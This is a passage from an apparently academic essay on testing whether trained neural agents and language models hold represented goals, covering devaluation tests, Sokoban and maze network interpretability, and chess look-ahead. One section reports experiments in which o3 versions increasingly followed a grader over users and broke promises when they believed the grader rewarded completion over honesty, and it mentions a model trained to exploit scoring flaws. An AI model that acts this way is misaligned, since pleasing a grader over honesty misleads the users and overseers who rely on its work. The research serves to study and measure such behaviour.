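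Now suppose the cheese is still good but we swap the two later passages. We put the agent in each room, and it discovers that the red room's passage now leads to water and the blue room's to cheese. It corrects its predictions for both rooms. But its prediction for the left door is a separate entry in the table, and it is still cheese. Back at the start, the agent goes left and gets water. A version of C that stores one prediction per step can link "left door to red room" with "red room to water" and go right.

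| Change, with no new runs from the start | B (cached values) | Successor representation | C (linked one-step predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese loses its value | Left | Right | Right |
| Later passages are swapped | Left | Left | Right |

Right is the correct choice in both rows. The successor agent is also slow to recover from the second change. If each trip moves its prediction halfway towards what it now expects from the next room, it values left at $0.5 + 0.5 \times (1/2)^n$ after $n$ trips. That value falls to 0.75, then 0.625, but always stays above the 0.5 it expects from the right, so the agent will find the cheese only if it tries the right-hand door for some other reason.

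After devaluation, the agent may not make the best choice, because its predictions assume the old policy. Suppose the red room has a second exit that leads to nuts worth 0.8. The agent always went for the cheese, so its table contains no expected visits to the nuts from the left door. When the cheese loses its value, the agent scores left at 0 and chooses water. An agent that planned two steps ahead would go left and take the nuts.

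The successor agent still does more than B. It has information about which actions lead to cheese, and when it chooses, it combines that information with the current value of cheese, which is means-ends reasoning. It only half meets the condition about recombining parts, because it can use a new valuation straight away but not a new fact about a later passage. A rat that passes Adams's test could be such an agent. To show that the rat plans, the experimenter would have to change the middle of a route as well as what lies at the end.

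### The two-step task

An experimenter can put a rat off its food only a few times, but the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, can yield hundreds of choices from one subject. In a version using our maze, each door usually leads to its own room, but 30% of the time it leads to the other door's room. Each room then offers a choice between two options, whose chances of giving a reward drift between 25% and 75%.

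Suppose a player takes the left door, which rarely leads to the blue room, but ends up there this time and wins. A player with cached values raises the score for "left" and tends to choose it again. A player who knows the layout concludes that the blue room is good and tends to switch to the right door, which usually leads there. Researchers call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, because only the second uses a model of where actions lead. The table shows what each player tends to do next, along with a third kind of player described below.

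| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based | Reward as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win after the usual route | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Win after the unusual route | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Loss after the usual route | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Loss after the unusual route | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |

According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016), people's choices show a mixture of the two patterns. But the model-based agent earns no more reward than the model-free one. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the model-free agent won 55.8% of the time and the model-based agent 55.7%. Kool and colleagues also found no advantage over a wide range of settings. They then designed a version of the task in which planning earns more reward, and people relied on planning more.

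Akam and colleagues studied a simpler version that suits animals better. The player's choice leads to its usual room 80% of the time, and each room has only one option. One room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two occasionally swap. A player who always knew which room was better would win $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the time. The model-based agent won 64.9% of the time and the model-free agent 59.4%.

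In this version, even the plain model-free agent produced the supposedly model-based pattern. When the agent's scores clearly favour one door, that door is usually the better one, and the agent is likely to choose it again whatever happens next. The better door also leads to more wins by the usual route and more losses by the unusual one, so these results tend to come before a repeated choice even though the agent does not use the route. Akam and colleagues could remove this false signal by including in the statistical analysis whether the previous choice was the better one.

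The pattern is harder to remove for an agent that treats the last reward as a cue. This agent learns four rules: go left after a win in the red room or a loss in the blue room, and go right after a win in the blue room or a loss in the red room. Model-free learning can produce these rules as habits, and they lead to the last column of the table. Only the most recent trial affects this agent, whereas the influence of earlier trials on a model-based agent fades gradually, so an analysis of several past trials can tell the two agents apart.

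Another agent keeps a running estimate of which room is currently better and always chooses the same door when it favours a given room. It wins about as often as the model-based agent, and the influence of past trials on its choices fades in the same way. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting mathematical models of each strategy to the agent's choices and comparing the fits. This method works if the agent's actual strategy is among the candidates. A researcher who had not thought of that strategy would have concluded that the agent was evaluating the results of its actions.

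### Early tests on trained networks

The two-step task became important for machine learning in 2018, when Jane Wang and colleagues used it to test a recurrent neural network, whose activity carries information from one step to the next. They trained the network with a model-free algorithm, which simply strengthens rewarded behaviour, and then froze its connections, so that it could adapt to new results only through its activity. The trained network made the choices expected of a model-based player and adapted much more cleverly than controller B.

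The result shows that we cannot infer the type of controller from the type of training. But the choice pattern alone does not show that Wang and colleagues' network predicted which room each action would lead to. The agent with the running estimate makes very similar choices, and a recurrent network is well suited to keeping such an estimate in its activity.

Another early test moved the outcome. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). When the coin was somewhere else, the agents could run past it to the end of the level. This became the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. As with the mazes that had cheese in the corner, we cannot tell whether the agents were heading for a place or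 had a habit of moving in one direction. A level that ended on the left would separate the two, much as a new starting point does for a rat in the plus maze.

An earlier goal can persist through later training and affect what an agent learns next. Brown and Young trained maze agents on two objects in turn. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even if the second object did not share them. When the two objects did share a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new object's other feature. For example, an agent that learned to seek red squares and then red circles would learn less about circles because it already valued red. So when a developer changes what training rewards, the system may still value the old outcome.

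### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the logic of these tests to language models. In their promise-breaking experiment with OpenAI's o3, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task instead of honesty multiplied a late version's odds of breaking a promise by about 68, but an early version's by only about 2.

They put the beliefs into invented training documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt, or recognise it as a test and act accordingly. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader or another party preferred but not how AI systems responded, so a model could not just imitate behaviour it had read about.

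Changing one belief at a time did not work. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then trained it on documents in which European law favoured a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must approve of obeying the law, and adopted the style. A model that wants to please its users might similarly adopt whatever the grader rewards, on the assumption that users want it too. That is why Højmark and colleagues always set the grader $G$ against another party $D$, with their preferences swapped between two copies of the model. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$, and $\neg f$ is the opposite feature, the measure is

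$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The gap is 1 if a model always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows the other party, and 0 if it ignores both. Most of the tests used features that nobody has much reason to care about, such as whether quotation marks are single or double.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version followed the party it had learned to please. For instance, when the grader and users disagreed about how to build a list, the gap for the grader-pleasing version was 81 percentage points. The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original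 model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users, but it makes a small gap in the grader's favour hard to interpret.

They then tested four successive versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks, with 36 retrained copies of each version. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to documents about authorities. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on the promise-keeping task, but results were mixed on two other sets. In a separate test, the average gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, compared with 33 for the original.

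No one had rewarded these models for using single quotation marks after they read the documents, so a cached score for that style cannot explain the change. The models must have combined new information about the grader with something they had already learned. That could still be a rather general habit of finding out what the grader prefers and doing it. Such a habit uses information about the grader without predicting approval or valuing it.

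Like moving the cheese, the experiment changes how a model can earn approval but not how much approval is worth. The equivalent of outcome devaluation would be to convince a model that its scores no longer affect anything and see whether it still follows the grader. Even this test might not distinguish a goal from a habit in a model that valued a high score for its own sake.

### When the training text contains the result

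Unlike a rat, a language model has probably been trained on textbook accounts of animals that stop working for devalued food, and on essays about AI systems that try to please their graders. If it behaves as these texts describe, it may be pursuing an outcome or continuing a familiar kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber propose ways to separate these two explanations in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (November 2026). Their subject is psychiatry, but the problem is the same.

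Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and less anxious answers after a relaxation exercise. As a control, they give the same texts to models from other developers, which were trained on much the same literature but were not used in the experiment, and ask them to predict how a person would score. The forecasts of three such models matched both changes in direction and approximate size. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an anxious model from one that has learned how anxious people answer questionnaires. It also does not rule out anxiety in GPT-4, since an anxious model would give the same answers. If a forecast misses a result that keeps recurring, Schulz and Scheuber recommend looking inside the tested model for the cause.

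A forecast works as a control when the cause is a text that another model can read. When the cause is training, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the same model before that training, with the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy changes its behaviour in the same way, reading about the training is enough to produce the effect. If it does not, the training has added something, provided the copy can use such descriptions on another task. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies of psychiatric or similar states in machines and found that none of those on text-trained models had used either control.

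These controls would be useful for Højmark and colleagues' experiment but would not be easy to apply. A told copy would have the invented documents in its context, which Højmark and colleagues avoided because models may suspect a test. If the told copy ignored the grader, we would not know whether it lacked the disposition or had recognised the documents as invented. The comparison between versions of o3 helps more. All of them came from the same training run, so general familiarity with stories about AI systems that please their graders would not explain why later versions followed the grader more. But reward training might have strengthened a character the model had learned from such stories, which is another possibility Schulz and Scheuber want researchers to test.

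Both difficulties arise when a language model takes the two-step task. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3 showed signs of model-based planning in a choice task presented as text. Habits like those of Akam and colleagues' agents can produce such signs, and a language model could also reproduce them from the literature on such tasks, which describes what a planner does.

### Devaluation tests on machines

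Researchers have run devaluation tests on artificial agents, but some of these agents had a goal-directed part by design. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulated an agent with a fast habitual system and a slower one that works out the results of actions. After 40 training trials, the agent changed its behaviour as soon as the outcome lost its value, but after 240 it did not. By then its habitual scores for the two options were so distinct that consulting the slower system no longer seemed worthwhile. The simulation offers a possible explanation of why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever after its outcome is devalued, but it cannot show which kind of controller training produces when nobody builds in both.

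Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, come closer with a simulated robot whose neural networks learn to navigate from camera images. The robot forms a habitual "intention" from what it sees and a goal-directed one by searching for a way to reach a remembered view of a place where it earned a high reward. It then averages the two, giving more weight to the more certain one, so a habitual intention with a quarter of the other's variance gets 80% of the weight. Han and colleagues also devalued a reward in a T-maze, but the robot went on learning afterwards, so a change in its route could come from relearning. The search for a rewarded view was also part of the design, although the networks that carry it out were trained.

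Another line of work draws on Edward Tolman's studies of latent learning. Rats that had explored a maze without food improved abruptly once food appeared, apparently because they had already learned the layout. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report a similar effect in language models. They first trained models on their own answers to mathematics problems without checking whether the answers were right, and then trained them with rewards. One seven-billion-parameter model reached an average score of 55.6% this way, compared with 54.8% when trained with rewards throughout. But the first stage only makes a model more likely to give answers it already tends to give. It may improve existing skills without teaching the model what its actions lead to, which is what Tolman's rats had learned. Tests of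 whether language-model agents still collect keys in a grid world when the keys are useless are closer to devaluation.

Schulz and Scheuber propose, but have not run, a machine version of Adams's experiment. An agent would learn by trial and error which responses earn which outcomes, with one copy training briefly and an identical copy training for a long time. The experimenters would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. To match Adams's experiment, the separate phase would have to present the outcome without the response that used to earn it. Otherwise the phase would just retrain the response.

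The experiment compares the two explanations of compulsive behaviour that de Wit and colleagues discuss. The table gives Schulz and Scheuber's predictions for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome.

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns what | After silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar after brief and long training | Impaired | Agent still responds |
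| Excess habit | Persists only after long training | Intact | Agent stops responding |

A language model could produce the results in the first two columns from what it has read about habits, so Schulz and Scheuber would compare those results with forecasts. They put more weight on the last column because silencing part of the network changes how it processes the input but not the input itself. A forecast based on the input therefore can't predict the effect. Experimenters can run this test only if they can find the goal-directed and habitual parts in the network and tell them apart.

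## Plans found inside agents trained on games and mazes

Researchers must find the goal-directed part of a network before they can silence it, and they have come closest with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

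Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and it carries the result over to the next move. In training, it earns reward for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and loses a small amount of reward with every move. It has no built-in component for predicting the effects of its moves. A copy that Bush and colleagues trained solves 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind it trained on.

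The agent's behaviour already hinted at planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that making the agent stand still for six steps before its first move raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. An agent acting only on habit should gain nothing from these "thinking steps", but the network might be using them only to take in the board, not to plan. To tell whether it is planning, we have to see what changes inside the network while it waits.

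### Reading the plan with probes

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. The board does not show these labels, because they depend on what the agent does later. If a probe predicts them correctly early in a level, the network must therefore contain information that predicts the agent's own behaviour.

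The probes are very simple. Each takes the 32 numbers $g$ that one layer holds for a square and gives every possible answer $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

where the weights $w_k$ come from watching the agent play 3,000 levels. The answer with the highest score wins. Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the true "left" squares that it finds):

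$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Averaged over the five answers, the probes scored 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's steps in the best layer.

A large probe that sees the whole board might learn some Sokoban itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw description of the board, and it scored 0.25 for box pushes and 0.23 for steps. This baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the raw board contains no information about its surroundings, whereas the network has already mixed in information from nearby squares. In a fairer comparison using 3 × 3 patches, the baseline for box pushes rose to 0.52, but the probe on the network still scored 0.95.

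A probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 shows how easily this problem can arise. It accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the network's own estimate of future reward. Every step carries a penalty, so the number of steps remaining almost determines that estimate. The researchers think the probe was probably counting the squares on the agent's planned path, although its accuracy could be mistaken for evidence of an internal valuation. When they looked for separate values attached to separate plans, they found none.

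An agent may also contain information that it doesn't use. In the same study, a probe for the agent's steps had an F1 score of 72%, but changing the information it detected altered the agent's move as intended only 7% of the time. A probe can detect something that accompanies the plan as easily as it detects the plan itself.

Probe results can also count against a hypothesis. If the network stored its plan as a list of moves, a probe should be able to read off what the agent will do three or seven steps ahead. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer, with 10,240 weights each, and they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network seems to store its plan more as directions attached to squares on the board than as a list of moves.

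### Watching the plan form

An agent can forecast its own moves without planning. A network could act from habit and also predict where that habit will take it, much as a successor representation does. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the agent evaluates its forecast and revises it before acting.

The researchers made the agent stand still for five "thinking steps", which gave it 15 extra updates, and read the arrows after each update. The arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent went on to do. The most revealing levels have a dead-end corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and a second target at the mouth with a second box beside it. Pushing the second box straight onto its target earns a quick reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels with no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed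 three to do so when it was 14 squares long.

In the long-corridor examples, the arrows at first showed the agent making the fatal push. Over the next few updates, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once it reached the entrance, the arrows changed and the agent pushed the nearby box out of the way instead. Nothing on the board had changed, so the new plan must have come from further computation on the same information. This is good evidence of evaluation, though it rests on people's interpretation of pictures of hand-made levels. However, other pictures show that the agent sometimes kept to its old plan even after the experimenters removed a wall partway through a level, opening a shorter route.

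Training also seems to have taught the network to take extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops in which the agent walked around without touching a box and returned to where it started, most of them near the beginning of a level. Each loop reduces the agent's reward, but on hard levels the accuracy of the plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early loops.

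### Changing the plan

If the arrows guide the agent, changing them should change its route. The weights a probe uses to recognise "left", $w_{\text{left}}$, can also write "left" into the network when added to the activations at the chosen square. This activation intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe detects.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained, random probes. The table gives the success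 rates for edits to each layer.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route, but their results varied widely. In layer 3, the standard deviation across five random probes was 38 percentage points, so at least one of them must have worked more than two thirds of the time. Disturbing the short path in almost any way may sometimes drive the agent off it. The trained vectors were much more reliable, but the averages make the difference look larger than it is.

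A further experiment avoids most of this difficulty because the edit had to make the agent play better, and a random disturbance is much less likely to solve a puzzle than to cause a detour. The experiment used 200 levels with a corridor that a careless push would block. The agent failed every time unless it had thinking steps, but writing in the missing part of the plan enabled it to solve levels without them. However, one variant of the edit, which changed only the box's route in layer 2, did no better than random vectors.

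Interventions can mislead by pushing the network into states it never enters on its own. Bush and colleagues found that their edits worked less well when they made the vectors too large, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits could make the agent move at random. An edit that fails for this reason does not show that the information is unused, and an edit that succeeds may have worked by breaking something. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reduced the problem by making the smallest change to the activations $h$ that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

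$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's weight vector. If the score is already at least $\alpha$, nothing changes. On hard levels from a standard collection, these edits sent a box in the chosen direction 49% of the time. The agent tended to resist pushes that would have trapped the box. If the experimenters tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the figure rose to 82.5%.

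When the edits stopped, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. An agent with a goal should respond this way to a bad plan that someone else has inserted. But the agent may have recovered just because the editing was incomplete, since it changed one square and left contradictory information on the others.

Even an intervention that always works does not show that the edited state is part of a plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found four channels that the network uses only to pass on its next move. Editing these changed the move 99.7% of the time, the highest rate for any group of channels. Controller A, which has no plan, could have a "turn left" unit that would do equally well in such a test.

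### Removing parts and tracing the circuit

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels without using probes and found that many could be read directly. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They classed 59 as path channels, which hold the planned movements of the boxes and the agent. Of the other 37, eight mainly marked targets, boxes or the agent, eight dealt with the next move, and 21 had no clear meaning.

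Reading the channels directly also showed why edits based on the earlier probe had worked less well. The probe had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, as well as to those that carried it. For the agent's movements, editing the relevant channels succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits based on the probe.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the classification by ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring how much worse it performs. They erased what some channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current view of the board. This removes a channel's memory while leaving its activity fairly normal. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Some of that gap could be due to there being more path channels, so they also erased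 random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced certain internal signals with their average values, the network could not solve a single level. Ablation of this kind shows that the network needs those signals, but not what they do. It can also miss parts that matter, because removing one of two circuits that do the same job may do little harm.

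Circuit analysis tries to work out from the network's weights how each state leads to the next. In this network the important weights are kernels, 3 × 3 grids that determine how much each neighbouring square contributes to a square's new value. In a row of seven squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, one set of kernels detects the box and the target and switches on "box right" at squares 1 and 6. A forward kernel then copies the signal one square to the right at each update, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. After one update the signal covers squares 1, 2, 5 and 6, and after two it covers squares 1 to 6, which completes the route.

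Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to extend paths straight and turn only when necessary. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels copy back along the path, erasing it square by square to a point where it can continue in another direction. If two routes from a box remain, the channels for the different directions suppress one another, and the stronger one stays active. Separate long-term channels store moves for later, so two boxes can pass through the same square in different directions at different times.

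These kernels contain information about what actions do, because "push right" leads to the next square on the right and not into a wall. They also show that this small network, which copes with changing layouts, partly follows a spreading signal and partly compares routes. Its behaviour alone had left open which of the two it did. The signal spreads from both ends, records directions as it goes, and leaves complete routes that compete with one another. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because they found no sign of it holding several plans at once and choosing between them. The later study shows it doing this in a level with two equally good routes. Both appear at first, and one then suppresses the other. When the experimenters cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

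Several other tests support the account. In one level, the experimenters turned the negative values at a dead end into positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the pruning in 85% of cases for the long-term channels but only 49% for the short-term ones. The account also explains why the network cannot solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. The signals fade as paths grow longer, and multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2, with no further training, let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. A description that only fitted the data after the fact would probably not have suggested this fix.

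Networks can nevertheless solve the same task in several ways, and a description of one circuit may omit others that contribute. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start. They cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. The design may also encourage this solution, because its channels have the same shape as the board. Their 2025 study covered only this design, but in 2024 they read a similar plan from a different kind of network, which has no memory between moves and computes a new plan for each one.

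### From a plan to a goal

The Sokoban network meets several of the conditions for a represented goal. It has information about what its actions do, uses that information to choose, and acts on that choice. It also combines familiar parts in new ways, since it can solve layouts it has never seen. It is less clear whether anything in the network represents the outcome, and whether the value it places on that outcome could change while everything else stayed the same.

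The activity that marks target squares is the obvious candidate for a represented goal. Paths start from the targets and stop when they reach them, so this activity clearly helps to shape the plan. If it works as a goal, moving it should send the boxes somewhere else. In a similar test in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, then edited the network so that the probe predicted a different one. The agent changed its behaviour accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the more generous count.

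That result counts against the idea that the network has a separate "next target" setting, but it is weak evidence that the network has no goal. The probe's F1 score was only 54%, so it may have found the wrong direction in the network's activity. The network also receives a fresh view of the board at every step, which would contradict the edit. Or the network may choose only among routes, with the target being wherever the winning route ends. A better experiment would move the activity in the channels that the 2025 study identified as marking targets, and keep it there while the network builds its plan.

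In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, with an internal objective as well as an internal search. They regard the strength of the path signals as a kind of value, because it spreads back from targets and obstacles and determines which route the network takes. They also show that this value differs from the training reward. Training penalised the agent for each step, but the network does not give longer routes lower scores. It usually picks the shorter route because the signal has less distance to cover, so it connects sooner.

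To show this, the experimenters started the network with two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each lacked its last two squares, but chose the shorter one when the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two. In ordinary levels, then, an observer would say that the agent prefers short routes, and a utility function with a penalty per step would fit its choices well. This is an as-if preference that results from how the search works rather than from a stored value, like the habit of bringing out the queen early in Dennett's chess program.

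The case for search is strong, but these results weaken the case for an explicitly represented objective. The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the kernels that start and stop the paths, and there may be no separate valuation that could be changed without disrupting the planning. A devaluation test would help, in which experimenters train the network on targets of two colours, make one colour worthless in a separate phase without any box-pushing, and see whether the network immediately stops planning routes to that colour.

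### A maze network that follows its cheese signal

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), had more success in moving an agent's internal representation of an outcome. It examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top-right region. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the agent went to the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of distance between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes diverged predicted its choice with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese".

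Mini and colleagues found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network follows the position of the cheese. To find out whether the network uses them, they replaced these channels' activity with values recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes divide changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% shows that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese. The replacement values come from a real run of the network, so each is normal on its own, but their combination with the rest of the network's activity may not be.

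They then chose a place in the maze and set the matching number in one of these channels, one of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, to a high value. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. The target edits in Sokoban failed to produce this kind of redirection. The maze edit worked better for places near the route to the top-right corner, and changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers had not found. Someone who ablated the 11 channels and saw the agent still reach the cheese might wrongly conclude that those channels did nothing.

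Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. The channels represent where the cheese is and help determine where the agent goes. But a signal can attract the agent without being part of means-ends reasoning. A moth's brain could contain a signal for the direction of a lamp, and changing that signal would redirect the moth whether or not it predicts anything about reaching the lamp. The mazes are new each time, so the network must work out at least part of its route from the layout, but the experiments do not show how. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it, which suggests a rather simple attraction that is stronger when the cheese is close in the picture.

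Researchers have documented a plan well in the Sokoban network but haven't shown that they can control the outcome, while in the maze network they have shown such control but haven't documented a plan well. Evidence of both in one network would make a much stronger case for a represented goal than either study does.

### A chess network that overrules its own look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. The network is trained to predict which moves the search will favour. It could learn to do this without planning, so it was an open question whether the network looks ahead when it plays without the search.

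Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave three reasons to think that the network they studied looks ahead, at least in some positions. The network handles each square of the board separately, so they could test which squares matter to its choice of move. They altered a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity into the network's processing of the original position, one square at a time. Copying the activity for the square where a piece would land two turns later had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. Finally, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network finds a single best line.

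Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these results and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

While Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that the network gets right, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that it gets wrong after apparently solving them. They used the logit lens, which shows the move a network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. Using the same selection rules for both groups, they found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 of these "forgotten" ones, more than one for every three solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles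 end in checkmate.

With 15 layers, a right answer might sometimes appear by luck. But when Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The network's separate estimate of the chance of winning was also higher after the correct move than after the chosen one in 97% of cases. The look-ahead had found the correct move, but the last layers replaced it with another.

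Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. The correct move involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and the network usually replaces it with a quiet move. When they pushed the network's activity away from safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their explanation, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems, because making the network more aggressive should recover many sacrifices even in positions where look-ahead had contributed little.

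Either way, finding a plan in a network does not guarantee that the plan determines the network's actions. In some positions, this network comes fairly close to Shah's imaginary agent that ignores its own predictions, although nobody designed it that way. Researchers who study only an agent's successes will miss such cases, because the plan and the action agree when the agent succeeds.

### A classifier for goal-directedness

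Each of these studies took a great deal of work on a single network. Training one classifier to detect whether any network is goal-directed would be much quicker. Xu and Rivera tried this. Their examples of goal-directed networks were ones trained on sparse rewards, which an agent earns in only a few situations, such as when it reaches a particular square. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this choice of examples.

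The choice has some logic, because an agent that gets no reward until it reaches one place must learn to head there from a distance, so its behaviour will tend to look purposeful. But the label describes the training, and a reward at the end of each run could have produced any of the three maze controllers, two of which have no represented goal. The label can also exclude agents that plan. The Sokoban network received some reward or penalty at every step, so its training was not sparse, yet it is the best-documented planner of the networks described here.

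Ng and colleagues' reward bonuses make the problem worse, because they can turn a sparse reward into one that arrives at every step without changing which policies are best. Two networks could then learn the same behaviour, and perhaps the same internal process, but have opposite labels. A classifier that told them apart would be detecting traces of their training. This could be true even if the classifier were highly accurate on new networks, because those networks would be labelled in the same way.

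Testing each network would give a fairer label. The tests would check whether the network responds immediately when an outcome loses its value, and whether changing its internal plan or its signal for the outcome redirects its behaviour. This would require much of the work the classifier was meant to save, but only for the networks used to train it.

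## Consistent preferences in language models

The Sokoban and maze agents show what they prefer only through their moves, but a language model can also answer questions about outcomes. An experimenter can ask which of two outcomes the model prefers and repeat this until there are enough answers to fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models. They concluded that large language models have coherent value systems that their developers did not deliberately give them. The utilities were fitted to the models' answers, so other experiments are needed to find out whether the models also act on these preferences.

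### Fitting utilities to answers

The outcomes were single sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt listed two of them as options A and B, and the model had to reply with one letter. Models do not always give the same answer, so the researchers usually ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome $o$ a mean utility $\mu_o$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$. To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, we divide the difference between their means by the combined spread of the noise:

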